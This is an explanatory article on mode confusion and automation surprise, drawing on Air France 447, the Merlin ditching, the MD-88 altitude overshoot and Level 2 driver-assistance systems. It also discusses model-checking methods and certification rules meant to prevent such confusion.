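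The share of accidents involving an error is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same error occurs on flights that end normally. The group had that comparison for some errors. Pilots failed to cross-check each other's inputs and actions in almost 60 percent of the accidents, more than twice the rate that observers saw on ordinary flights. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of ordinary flights and a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents, which fits Woods and Sarter's view that the starting event is often unremarkable. The group had no comparison for mode selection errors, because it added that category itself and the observers had not used it.

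The observers' written notes give some idea of how crews stop a misreading from growing. The group studied more than 2,200 accounts of flights on which an observer had rated the crew's use of automation outstanding or poor to marginal. Use of modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the low ratings in the climb and in the descent and landing. Crews who made all the required callouts and checks still sometimes became confused. Those who avoided confusion did so by anticipating what a mode would do, and they briefed each other in more depth than the procedures required.

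Avi-Go also claims that the FAA found "automation-related surprise" in 23 percent of accidents and 45 percent of incidents, but the FAA group did not measure that. The 23 percent is the share of accidents in which the automation used a different control strategy from the one pilots would use. The 45 percent is the share of major incidents in which the automation did not work well under unusual conditions. Investigators often examine an incident because something unusual happened, so the high figure is unsurprising.

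### Complacency or complexity

Researchers disagree about why surprises happen. Some blame complacency, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) defines as an operator "no longer applying the appropriate automation supervision and monitoring". In Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 model of complacency, as De Boer and Dekker summarize it, people come to trust a reliable system too much, pay less attention to it and lose track of the situation. This tendency grows as long as nothing contradicts their trust.

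The other school blames the complexity of the system and the situation. De Boer and Dekker cite as an example a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding. The pilots overlook signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large, and then revise it. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the two models against each other.

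| Question | Prediction from complacency | Prediction from complexity | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall after the surprise? | It may fall considerably | It need not fall | 59% reported no change and 9% a large fall |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor situational awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction |

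De Boer and Dekker conclude that the complexity model fits on all three points. They argue that using labels such as "complacency" only blames the operator and explains nothing.

Supporters of the complacency model have a strong reply, because none of these tests separates the models well. The predictions about trust are compatible, since trust that "may" fall can also stay the same. And 41 percent of the pilots did report at least some loss of trust. Pilots who blamed the surprise on their own typing error would have had no reason to trust the automation less.

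In the survey, 89 percent of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, but this is partly because it asked them about moments when they had been surprised. The figure is also compatible with complacency, because a pilot who has not been watching closely can still eventually notice that the aircraft is in the wrong place. De Boer and Dekker inferred from the complacency model that alerts or colleagues would reveal most surprises.

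The answers about causes are the most open to dispute. De Boer and Dekker think that most of the 63 percent who cited a malfunction had misunderstood a working system, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable. That is plausible, but it relies on their judgment over the pilots'. They also report that over-trust made up only 12 percent of the answers, or 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Since pilots could give several reasons, they cited over-trust in 21 percent of the 180 surprises. The paper gives 19 percent for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. If that is a share of surprises, as the 63 percent must be, pilots cited over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

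The FAA's figures do not settle the matter either:

| Factor | Accidents | Major incidents | Pilots' reports to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots were out of the loop | 54% | over 50% | about 12% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| The automation was too complex | about 12% | about 35% | 6% |
| Training was inadequate | 50% | 30% | about 16% |

Overconfidence was more common than excessive complexity in the accidents, but less common in the major incidents. The group classified what investigators wrote, so these results partly reflect which explanations investigators prefer.

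A deeper problem with the concept of complacency is that nobody can call a pilot's monitoring inadequate without knowing what adequate monitoring is. Parasuraman and Manzey's model assumes there is an optimal way to allocate attention, but Sarter's review for the FAA concluded that nobody has established what effective scanning looks like. Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for such a standard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found no strong link between high reported trust and poor monitoring. That finding weakens both the survey as a test of their model and the claim that trust causes poor monitoring.

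In many cases, over-trust and misunderstanding are the same belief. The trainee on Asiana 214 relied too heavily on the autothrottle to protect his speed because he did not know that it would not respond in HOLD. The dispute matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. An airline that blames complacency will urge pilots to watch more closely, which Mumaw and colleagues argued is unlikely to work for long. One that blames complexity will look at the automation's design and its own training.

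### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had temporarily blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from their normal mode to alternate law, in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft.

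The fault was brief, and the aircraft could have kept flying at the same pitch and power, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. He kept making mostly nose-up inputs as it fell, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way and landed safely.

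The other pilot read out the change to alternate law from the display soon after it happened. The recordings do not show whether the pilot flying took this in, or whether he thought the aircraft was still protected against stalling. The BEA listed the difficulty of understanding what alternate law meant among several possible reasons the crew never identified the stall. Another was that the flight director had disappeared and come back, and may have shown guidance that made climbing seem right. Mode confusion is a reasonable explanation of part of the accident, but the BEA did not establish it.

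The crew also had little chance of working out why the stall warning behaved as it did. It sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depends on. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. This is an extreme example of the escalation principle, because the crew most needed to interpret the aircraft's systems when doing so was hardest.

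Accounts of the accident often mention startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm, that passes quickly. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they see. According to work by Rankin and colleagues that De Boer and Dekker quote, people may resolve a surprise with a quick correction, or they may need a longer effort to rethink the whole situation. Startle could help explain the first abrupt pull on the stick, but probably not several minutes of holding it back.

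Experiments support the idea that surprise itself harms performance. In a 2013 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots faced abnormal events that they regularly practiced. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. Crews may therefore cope less well in flight than in simulator sessions where they know what is coming.

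### The Merlin over the English Channel

On Air France 447, the automation responded to a fault by handing control to the crew. The automation on a Royal Navy helicopter kept working after a fault in 2024, but the crew mistook its response for a second fault.

The Merlin crashed during night deck-landing training with the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth on September 4, 2024. The next day, the Royal Navy said only that one person had died in a training incident, in a statement reproduced in The Aviationist's *One Crew Member Lost as Royal Navy Merlin HC4 Ditches* (2024). The British news site UKNIP summarizes the findings of a later report by the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates military accidents.

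A component in the second of the Merlin's three engines failed and made that engine produce too much power, and the automatic systems responded by reducing power from the other two. Cockpit warnings led the crew to believe that those two engines had failed, although they were working normally.

One pilot said three times within 21 seconds that the aircraft was flying on one engine, and nobody formally challenged him. The crew sent a Mayday call reporting a double engine failure and began to maneuver toward the ship for a running landing, in which the helicopter touches down while still moving forward. The investigators judged that the crew would "almost certainly" have landed safely this way.

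About a minute after the first failure, the aircraft commander suggested switching off the two engines that the crew thought had failed. The crew then moved both engines' switches straight from "FLIGHT" to "OFF", without the second crew member's confirmation that Merlin procedures require for critical switches. The helicopter now had only the faulty engine, which reached its speed limit and shut itself down. The crew could not restart the engines. Three minutes after the original failure, the helicopter hit the sea at about 62 knots, descending at almost 2,000 feet per minute. The pilot who had said they were on one engine died, and the other two crew members escaped.

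This closely matches the going-sour pattern, because the first fault was manageable and the crew's response turned it into a total loss of power. The mistake has the structure of a mode error, since shutting down the engine would have been a normal precaution if it had really failed. It is debatable whether "reduced by the automatic system" counts as a mode, but that state determines how the engine will behave when it is needed. The crew may not have experienced an automation surprise during the first minute, because they had an explanation that seemed to fit the warnings. A puzzled crew might have looked further before touching the switches.

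The helicopter's displays also contributed, but differently from those on Air France 447, where the pilots could read the name of the new mode. According to UKNIP, the Merlin's warnings pointed the crew toward the wrong conclusion, so if the crew had watched them more closely, they could have become more confident in it.

### Whether hindsight creates the confusion

Woods and Sarter warn that going-sour accidents look mysterious to people who know how they ended. Reviewers ask how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information, but it became critical only because of what happened next. Woods and Sarter's test for a going-sour accident is whether reviewers say that all the necessary data was available and nobody put it together. This test is weak because people say that about many kinds of accident. It also applies only after the outcome is known, so it can't be used to predict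 which surprises will go sour.

This objection applies especially to mode confusion, because investigators who find an unexpected mode in a recording can always suggest that the crew was confused about it, while on most flights nobody checks. The estimated rate on ordinary flights depends heavily on how closely somebody looks. The Dutch survey suggests that a pilot notices a surprise on about 1 percent of flights, but in the 747 simulator study, where researchers staged a mode change, most of the pilots failed to correct it in time. If investigators examined ordinary flights as thoroughly as accidents, they would surely find far more than 1 percent, so the FAA's 27 percent of accidents may be less remarkable than it looks.

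The simulator studies also answer part of the objection. Sarter and Woods and the 747 researchers saw experienced pilots misread modes on flights where nothing bad happened, so the evidence for mode confusion does not depend on hindsight. Hindsight can still distort how much weight investigators give it in a particular accident.

The strength of the evidence for mode confusion varies between accidents. At Strasbourg, the investigators could not determine whether the crew had mistaken the mode or entered a number from memory. The Air France 447 recordings show that the crew did not understand what was happening, but not exactly what they believed about the flight controls. The Merlin crew stated their belief aloud, repeated it in a Mayday call and acted on it by switching off two working engines, before anyone knew how the flight would end. The effect of that action does not depend on a reviewer's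 interpretation.

Hindsight remains a problem for the other explanations of the Merlin accident. The investigators thought that "skill fade" had very likely undermined the crew's response, since both pilots needed to regain their deck-landing currency. Lapsed practice is easy to find after a crash, but to judge how much it mattered, investigators would need to know how often crews in the same position handle such an emergency well.

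Woods and Sarter argue that an accident always has several contributors, each necessary and none sufficient alone, and that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" makes no progress. They also caution against fixing only the most visible contributor, for example by adjusting one display or issuing one bulletin. The Merlin inquiry made 44 recommendations, covering engine maintenance, cockpit warnings, pilot training, rescue equipment and the helicopter's ability to protect its crew in a crash. The engine fault came from a diaphragm in the fuel system that a maintenance procedure had weakened. Inspectors checked 117 other suspect diaphragms and found potentially dangerous damage in ten.

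## Finding and removing mode confusion in design

Before an aircraft flies, designers can look for mode confusion by comparing a description of the machine with a description of what its operator believes about it. Each description is a state machine, meaning a set of states and the events that move the system between them. The operator's version is usually smaller, since a pilot can use an autopilot well without knowing all its internal states. A program applies the same events to both and reports any sequence of events after which they disagree.

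This technique, called model checking, works through every state the two descriptions can reach, while pilots in a simulator can try only a few of the possible sequences. However, its model of the pilot is far simpler than a real pilot. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argues that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols.

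### Three kinds of mismatch

Many differences between the two descriptions are harmless. If an autopilot has two climbing modes that both stop at the selected altitude, a pilot who thinks of them as one mode will still predict correctly where the climb ends. In a 2002 paper, Asaf Degani, whose cruise control sent him into an intersection, and Michael Heymann defined three mismatches that do matter:

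- Error state: the operator's model says the system is in one mode when it is in another.
- Blocking state: the system can make a mode change that the operator's model does not include.
- Augmenting state: the operator's model includes a mode change that the system cannot make.

The Bangalore crash probably involved a blocking state, because the crew may not have known about the change from altitude capture to open descent. The trainee on Asiana 214 had an augmenting state in his model, because he expected the autothrottle to leave HOLD when the aircraft got too slow. Either kind leads to an error state when the unexpected change happens or the expected one doesn't.

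### The MD-88 that climbed through 5,000 feet

NASA researcher Everett Palmer described an altitude deviation that Rushby later used to demonstrate the method. It happened during a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The crew had abandoned an approach and leveled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds airspeed and lets the climb rate vary, and altitude capture stayed armed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet that the autopilot switched to altitude capture mode by itself. The display showed the new mode, and the window for armed modes went blank.

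A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode. The autopilot had already used up the armed capture, so it had no altitude at which to stop. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at full speed, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

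The captain's diagnosis was wrong, because capture had armed normally. Three seconds before he turned the wheel, he had changed the climb mode without affecting the capture. Turning the wheel then would have changed only the rate of climb.

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables: its pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model has only one, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. In this model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The pilot expects capture, once armed, to stay in effect until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model leaves out altitude capture mode, but a pilot could reasonably regard that mode as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture.

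The two descriptions agree when the following condition holds:

pilot expects a level-off = capture is armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture

Six events can change the state. Four are pilot actions, namely selecting each of the three other pitch modes and pressing the capture button. The other two are getting near the selected altitude and reaching it. The program tries these in every order, and it found the following sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer:

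| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will level off | Pilot expects a level-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The last row is an error state. In the third row, the autopilot has changed mode without a command, but the pilot's prediction is still right, so that change alone does no harm. The problem arises at the next input, because the pilot's model predicts the wrong effect.

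Rushby knew about the incident before he wrote the model, so this result shows that the method can find this kind of problem, but doesn't show that it would have found this one in time. He also says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

Palmer and Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, had already analyzed the same incident. They wrote a formal description of the relevant logic, examined it by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude and holds it. Rushby made this change in his model and ran the program again.

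The repair removed the original problem but created another. If a pilot pressed altitude hold partway through a climb, the repaired autopilot would cancel the capture. A pilot who only wanted to pause the climb would still expect the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude after the climb resumed. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold suspends the capture instead of canceling it.

The next run found a problem with the capture button, which normally cancels a capture when pressed a second time. If the pilot did this after the autopilot had entered altitude capture mode, the capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during a capture, and the program then found no mismatch in any of the seven states the model could reach.

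Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot, but they had not reported this conflict. The logic was tiny and experts had examined it carefully, so the unreported conflict is a good argument for automatic checking. Each run took at most a quarter of a second, so designers could repeat the check after every change.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, and the program found many mismatches. He then added a light that is on whenever capture is armed and had the modeled pilot check it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was correct after each action, though it could be wrong between actions.

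This pilot reads displays much more reliably than the pilots in the 747 eye-tracking study did. The MD-88 captain could not have read a light in the tenth of a second between the mode change and his input, however attentive he was. A light could have helped him only if he had looked at it again during the last several hundred feet of the climb.

### Leveson's list of risky features

Designers can also search for features that tend to cause confusion, without describing the operator. Leveson and colleagues identified six in 1997, drawing on the work of Sarter and Woods. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, restates them. All the examples below except the second come from cases described earlier.

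| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One entry or indication can mean different things | "33" on the Air Inter A320 |
| Inconsistent behavior | Similar situations require different actions | Speed messages during a descent |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without an explicit command | A320 entering altitude capture |
| Operator authority limits | The system can refuse or restrict a command | 737 approach mode that would not switch off |
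| Unintended side effect | An input also changes something else | New cruise altitude that puts a 747 in VNAV ALT |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The system does not show what the operator needs to know | Car with no cruise control indicator |

The speed messages come from a flight management system that Rodriguez and colleagues made up for their analysis, starting from an MD-11 pilot's guide. If the aircraft is more than five knots too fast on the descent path, a message to add drag appears, and the pilot must extend the speedbrakes. If the aircraft is too slow, a similar message to reduce drag appears, but the pilot doesn't need to act because the system adds thrust itself once the speed is ten knots below the target.

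The same invented system has an indirect mode change that is poorly displayed. If the aircraft is still above a speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit starts to apply, the automation levels off and resumes the descent only when the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears on the keyboard unit, but the mode annunciation never changes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest also displaying when the descent stops and restarts, which would keep the indirect change but make it easier to notice.

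They also compared the pilot's guide with the software specification. The two gave different conditions for moving from cruise to an early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly would have had a wrong mental model. Manufacturers could run this kind of check on real manuals without guessing what pilots believe.

Programs can search for all six features. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a study that found each of them in a simplified flight guidance system. Another study examined an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. The researchers used a program to check whether the top line of the screen always showed one of the pump's three delivery messages while medicine was flowing. The program found that pressing a function key could replace the message during delivery.

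A search of this kind can produce many matches. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) analyzed a specification for a system used by drivers. They found 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one behavior, all caused by three ambiguities, and another 52 that broke at least one rule about what the system should tell the driver. A designer can rewrite the three ambiguous passages, but somebody has to decide which of the other 52 transitions matter. Some matches are useful features, such as altitude capture. Bolton and colleagues point out that a match does not show that anyone will be confused, because this kind of analysis leaves out what the operator knows.

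### What the method requires

Comparing machine and operator models requires a complete and correct specification of the mode logic. The program cannot find a surprise caused by a transition missing from the specification, and it may report problems that the real system does not have. Rushby reduces the work by modeling only mode changes, so his model allows physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. If the mode logic is described correctly, the model includes everything the real system can do, so if the model has no mismatch between machine and operator, neither does the system.

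The size of the model is a harder problem. Each new variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, which can exceed the computer's memory. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states, although he notes that similar programs routinely handle tens of millions. Bolton and colleagues note that an aircraft's speed and position vary continuously, and that the techniques available at the time could handle no more than about six continuous variables. Researchers nevertheless used newer techniques to find a known problem in the speed protection of an older version of the A320. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with a simulation of pilot and aircraft over time.

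The description of the operator is the weakest part. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and Norman, who named mode errors, argued that mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to run in their heads. Representing a mental model as a neat set of states makes it look more definite than it is.

Rushby answers that the method does not need the beliefs of any particular pilot. It looks for designs that violate a plausible mental model, such as one taken from training materials. Finding such a design is enough to justify a closer look at it, but not to estimate how many pilots it would surprise. The method also does not account for whether a pilot is distracted or remembers the right model at the right moment, so it would represent the Lion Air crew as able to reason as well as a pilot in cruise.

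Researchers have tried to make the operator model more realistic. Denis Javaux started with everything a pilot needs to know and weakened the parts that pilots rarely use, following a theory of how people learn from repeated experience. The resulting model leads to mode confusion in unusual conditions. This resembles what Sarter and Woods found when they asked pilots about stopping a takeoff at 40 knots.

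Other researchers model how people achieve their goals instead of how they think the machine works. Jan Bredereke used this approach on a telephone system with call waiting. A caller who has learned to switch between two calls by putting one on hold might phone the emergency services while talking to somebody who needs help. The phone does not allow emergency calls to be put on hold, so the caller cannot return to the first call to pass on the emergency services' instructions. Bolton and colleagues found no study that directly compared this approach with the use of mental models, so it is unclear which finds more problems.

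Heymann and Degani developed a procedure that derives an interface from a model of the machine and the distinctions an operator must be able to make. It merges machine states wherever this creates no mismatch with the machine's behavior, which gives the designer the least information that the display and training must supply. The procedure relies on somebody choosing the right distinctions. If an analyst thought it unimportant whether an autothrottle could activate on its own, the procedure would produce a simple interface that hid this.

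*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer alternative, adapting a hazard analysis method that covers people, software and organizations. This could catch problems that a comparison of two state machines misses, such as flaws in an airline's training, but it depends more on the analysts' judgment.

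Most of the successes that Bolton and colleagues report for mental-model comparisons in aviation are reconstructions of already known problems. They also note that formal modeling is not standard practice in interface design. The method is therefore much better established as a low-effort way to check proposed logic than as a way to predict accidents.

### Changing what the display says

A designer who finds a mismatch can change the machine's behavior or make that behavior easier to see. Displaying the mode name may not be enough. In the MD-88 case, the label "vertical speed" was correct both before the autopilot began the capture and after the captain canceled it, but the aircraft would have stopped at 5,000 feet only in the first case.

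*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes the same flaw in a later autopilot. The paper defines an autopilot's behavior by its targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed, and by how it controls thrust and pitch. The annunciation does not identify every combination of these. It shows the same text whether the aircraft will climb to its assigned altitude and stop or fly away from that altitude.

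In a 1998 NASA study, Feary and other researchers tested a display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. Airline pilots in three groups flew a complete flight in a simulator. The first group had neither the new display nor special training, the second had taken a course on how the vertical guidance works, and the third had both the course and the display. The second group did better than the first, and the third did better still. The difference between the second and third groups is good evidence that the display helped, but the study did not show how much it would help pilots who had not taken the course.

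Designers have less evidence that drawing more attention to the existing text would work. Nine of the 20 pilots in the 747 study looked at VNAV ALT and still did not act on it. A display that showed the aircraft would stay level at the top-of-descent point would have given those pilots the missing information, if they had read it.

### Training, callouts and fewer modes

Training can cover behavior that the display does not show. Sherry and colleagues developed a web-based tutor that simulates an autopilot panel and the main flight display. It gives the pilot an air traffic control instruction, such as a climb to 6,000 feet, and corrects mistakes immediately. At first it labels each knob with what it would do in the current situation, so the label on the vertical speed wheel changes when the aircraft begins to capture an altitude. These aids gradually disappear, so the pilot has to learn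 the rule before returning to a cockpit that does not display it.

Sherry and colleagues derived the lessons from the autopilot's own software, so the lessons avoid the mismatch between manual and machine that Rodriguez and colleagues found. They planned to compare airline pilots who used the tutor with others who studied the usual manuals, but their paper describes only the experiment's design. The approach is promising because a tutor can present rare situations as often as necessary.

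Better training would address many of the surprises that pilots report. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 558 reports from airline crews to NASA's confidential system in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation surprised the pilots. They identified a cause in 213 of these, and in 66 percent of those the pilots had made an error in operating the automation. More than half of these errors, or about a third of the surprises with a known cause, happened while the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

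Trippe and Mauro recommend better training, displays that predict the flight path, and arrival procedures that require fewer late changes, but they did not test any of these. Because the reports are voluntary, the percentages do not show how common each cause is in airline flying. They do suggest that no single remedy will be enough. Changing air traffic procedures could prevent some surprises without changes to pilot training or aircraft.

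Common advice is to turn off the automation after a surprise. Pilots went back to flying by hand in 45 percent of the reported cases where they had been using automation and Trippe and Mauro could tell how they responded. In the rest, they recovered with automation still on, often at the same level as before. Turning it off is sometimes the quickest way out of a confusing mode, but it gives the crew more to do, and the reports do not show which choice was safer in similar circumstances.

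The evidence for callouts is weaker because the crews in Björklund's study skipped most of them and usually made the rest before looking at the display. A callout can still help if the other pilot treats it as a prompt to check the mode.

Reducing the number of modes removes some errors completely, as it did in Tesler's text editor, but in an aircraft it shifts work to the pilot. If an autopilot could only descend at a selected angle, a pilot could not confuse the angle with a vertical speed, but would have to work out the angle whenever a controller asked for a particular rate. Sherry and colleagues report that many airlines have instead restricted the use of complicated functions, or trained pilots to use only part of them. This makes normal flying simpler, but a pilot can still activate an unused mode by accident.

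### What certification rules require

Section 25.1329 of the US aviation regulations covers autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust on large airliners. The FAA last rewrote it substantially in 2006. Manufacturers must design the functions, controls, indications and alerts to minimize errors and confusion about how the system behaves. The cockpit must show the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. This makes sense because a mode that a pilot has selected may be armed but not yet active, as the inertial navigation mode could be on Korean Air Lines 007.

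Several provisions address the kinds of failure described earlier:

- The function of a control such as the vertical speed knob must be clearly marked if this is necessary to prevent confusion.
- The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it by pushing on the flight controls, as the first officer did at Nagoya. A similar rule covers a pilot who overrides automatic thrust.
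- While the system is in use, it must have a means of keeping the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range.

The FAA certified the Boeing 777 in 1995, before it adopted this version of the rule, so the Asiana crash does not show that the current speed provision failed.

Section 25.1302, which took effect in the United States in 2013, applies to cockpit equipment more generally. It requires equipment behavior that matters to the crew to be "predictable and unambiguous". The equipment must let trained crews understand the effects of their actions when safe operation depends on it, and intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. This is close to a legal requirement for mode awareness, but the rule does not set an acceptable rate of confusion or require a particular test. A manufacturer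 can comply without comparing formal models of the autopilot and the pilot.

New rules also reach existing designs slowly. A manufacturer that updates an old aircraft may be able to keep some of the requirements that applied to the original. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, before section 25.1302 took effect in the United States.

After the two MAX crashes, the FAA required changes to MCAS before the aircraft could return to service in the United States. The revised function compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot counteract it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA also required new procedures and pilot training. The design changes made MCAS less dangerous even to a crew that misunderstood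 it, whereas training alone would have relied on the crew recognizing it in time.

Congress changed the certification process in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system on a large airliner that can change the flight path or speed without a command from the crew. The FAA should therefore know about a function like MCAS, but pilots benefit only if the information also reaches their manuals and training. The act also requires safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times.

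Under the act, the FAA could not certify a new airliner after December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped crews decide what to deal with first. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification. In return, it required additional safety features across the MAX fleet, including a way to silence false stall warnings like the one that sounded throughout the Lion Air flight. Boeing argued that a different alerting system on those two versions would itself be a risk, since pilots would switch between MAX aircraft that presented the same fault differently.

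## Mode confusion among drivers using driver assistance

Many new cars have modes much like an autopilot's, but their drivers have few of a pilot's safeguards. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft and pair them with a second pilot, and a crew at cruising altitude usually has minutes to sort out a misunderstanding. A car buyer may get no instruction beyond the owner's manual and normally has nobody checking which mode is on. Drivers may also have only seconds to correct a mistake, since a car at 75 mph covers about 550 feet in five seconds.

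### The modes a driver has to tell apart

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025), a paper on how researchers measure mode awareness in cars, notes that buyers can now get systems up to Level 3. A driver may meet four modes:

| Mode | What the car controls | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) | Speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead | Steer and watch the road |
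| Cruise control with lane centering (Level 2) | Speed, gap and steering within the lane | Watch the road with hands on the wheel |
| Hands-free driving on approved roads (Level 2) | Speed, gap and steering within the lane | Watch the road and be ready to steer |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | All of the driving, under certain conditions | Take over when the car requests it |

Level 2 includes both hands-on and hands-free systems, so drivers can't tell from the level alone whether they may let go of the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise has both kinds of mode, as described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has approved and mapped. The hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings. If a driver in hands-free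 mode presses the accelerator and passes 80 mph, the car automatically changes to hands-required mode. This is an indirect mode change, because the driver asked only for more speed.

Conditional (Level 3) automation gives the driver notice before handing back control. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers had 45 seconds to take over at the planned end of an automated stretch, but only eight seconds after an unexpected event such as a sensor failure. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 can't count on even eight seconds, because a Level 2 system relies on the driver to notice hazards it misses.

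Even drivers who know which mode is active may not be able to predict what the car will do. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the car can slow for a stopped vehicle if the sensors detect it with enough certainty. Ford's manual gives general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph limit. An owner whose car has often stopped behind a line of traffic in town could reasonably expect it to do the same on the highway.

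### When the steering stops and the cruise control does not

A driver will probably notice if all the assistance switches off, because the car starts to slow. Losing only the steering assistance is harder to notice, because the car keeps its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and on a straight road it may stay in its lane for several seconds before it drifts.

Lane centering can switch off because of worn lane markings, a sharp bend or the driver's own steering. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels it, but in others, including Ford's, it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. In a survey of 1,260 Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan owners, most thought their own car's lane centering would stay on when they steered within the lane, although the Tesla and GM systems did not work that way at the time. A Tesla owner who believed this could move over slightly to give a truck more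 room and switch off the steering assistance without expecting to.

*Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, a study of groups riding in a Model X, recorded a driver who had lost track of whether Autopilot, Tesla's combined cruise control and automatic steering, was on. When an experimenter asked the driver to turn it back on, the driver said they had thought it was on, then decided, "No, I think I turned it off." Eight groups, or 44 percent, talked about problems with the design of the automation. Mode confusion was only one of these problems, so the figure is not a rate of mode confusion.

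Earlier researchers had seen the same confusion among Tesla drivers but explained it differently. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, kept a diary of driving a Model S for six months and blamed the lack of noticeable audio warnings. She also had trouble with unexpected interactions between modes. Her diary covers one unusually well-informed driver, so it can't show how common these problems are. Banks and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, analyzed video of people driving a Model S in Autopilot on open roads. They suggested that Autopilot directs drivers' attention outside the car, away from the controls that show its status.

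Drivers using Level 2 systems are supposed to watch the road, so a display that shows the mode only visually competes for their attention. This is a good reason to signal a loss of steering assistance with a sound or vibration. But frequent alerts can annoy drivers, who may learn to ignore them.

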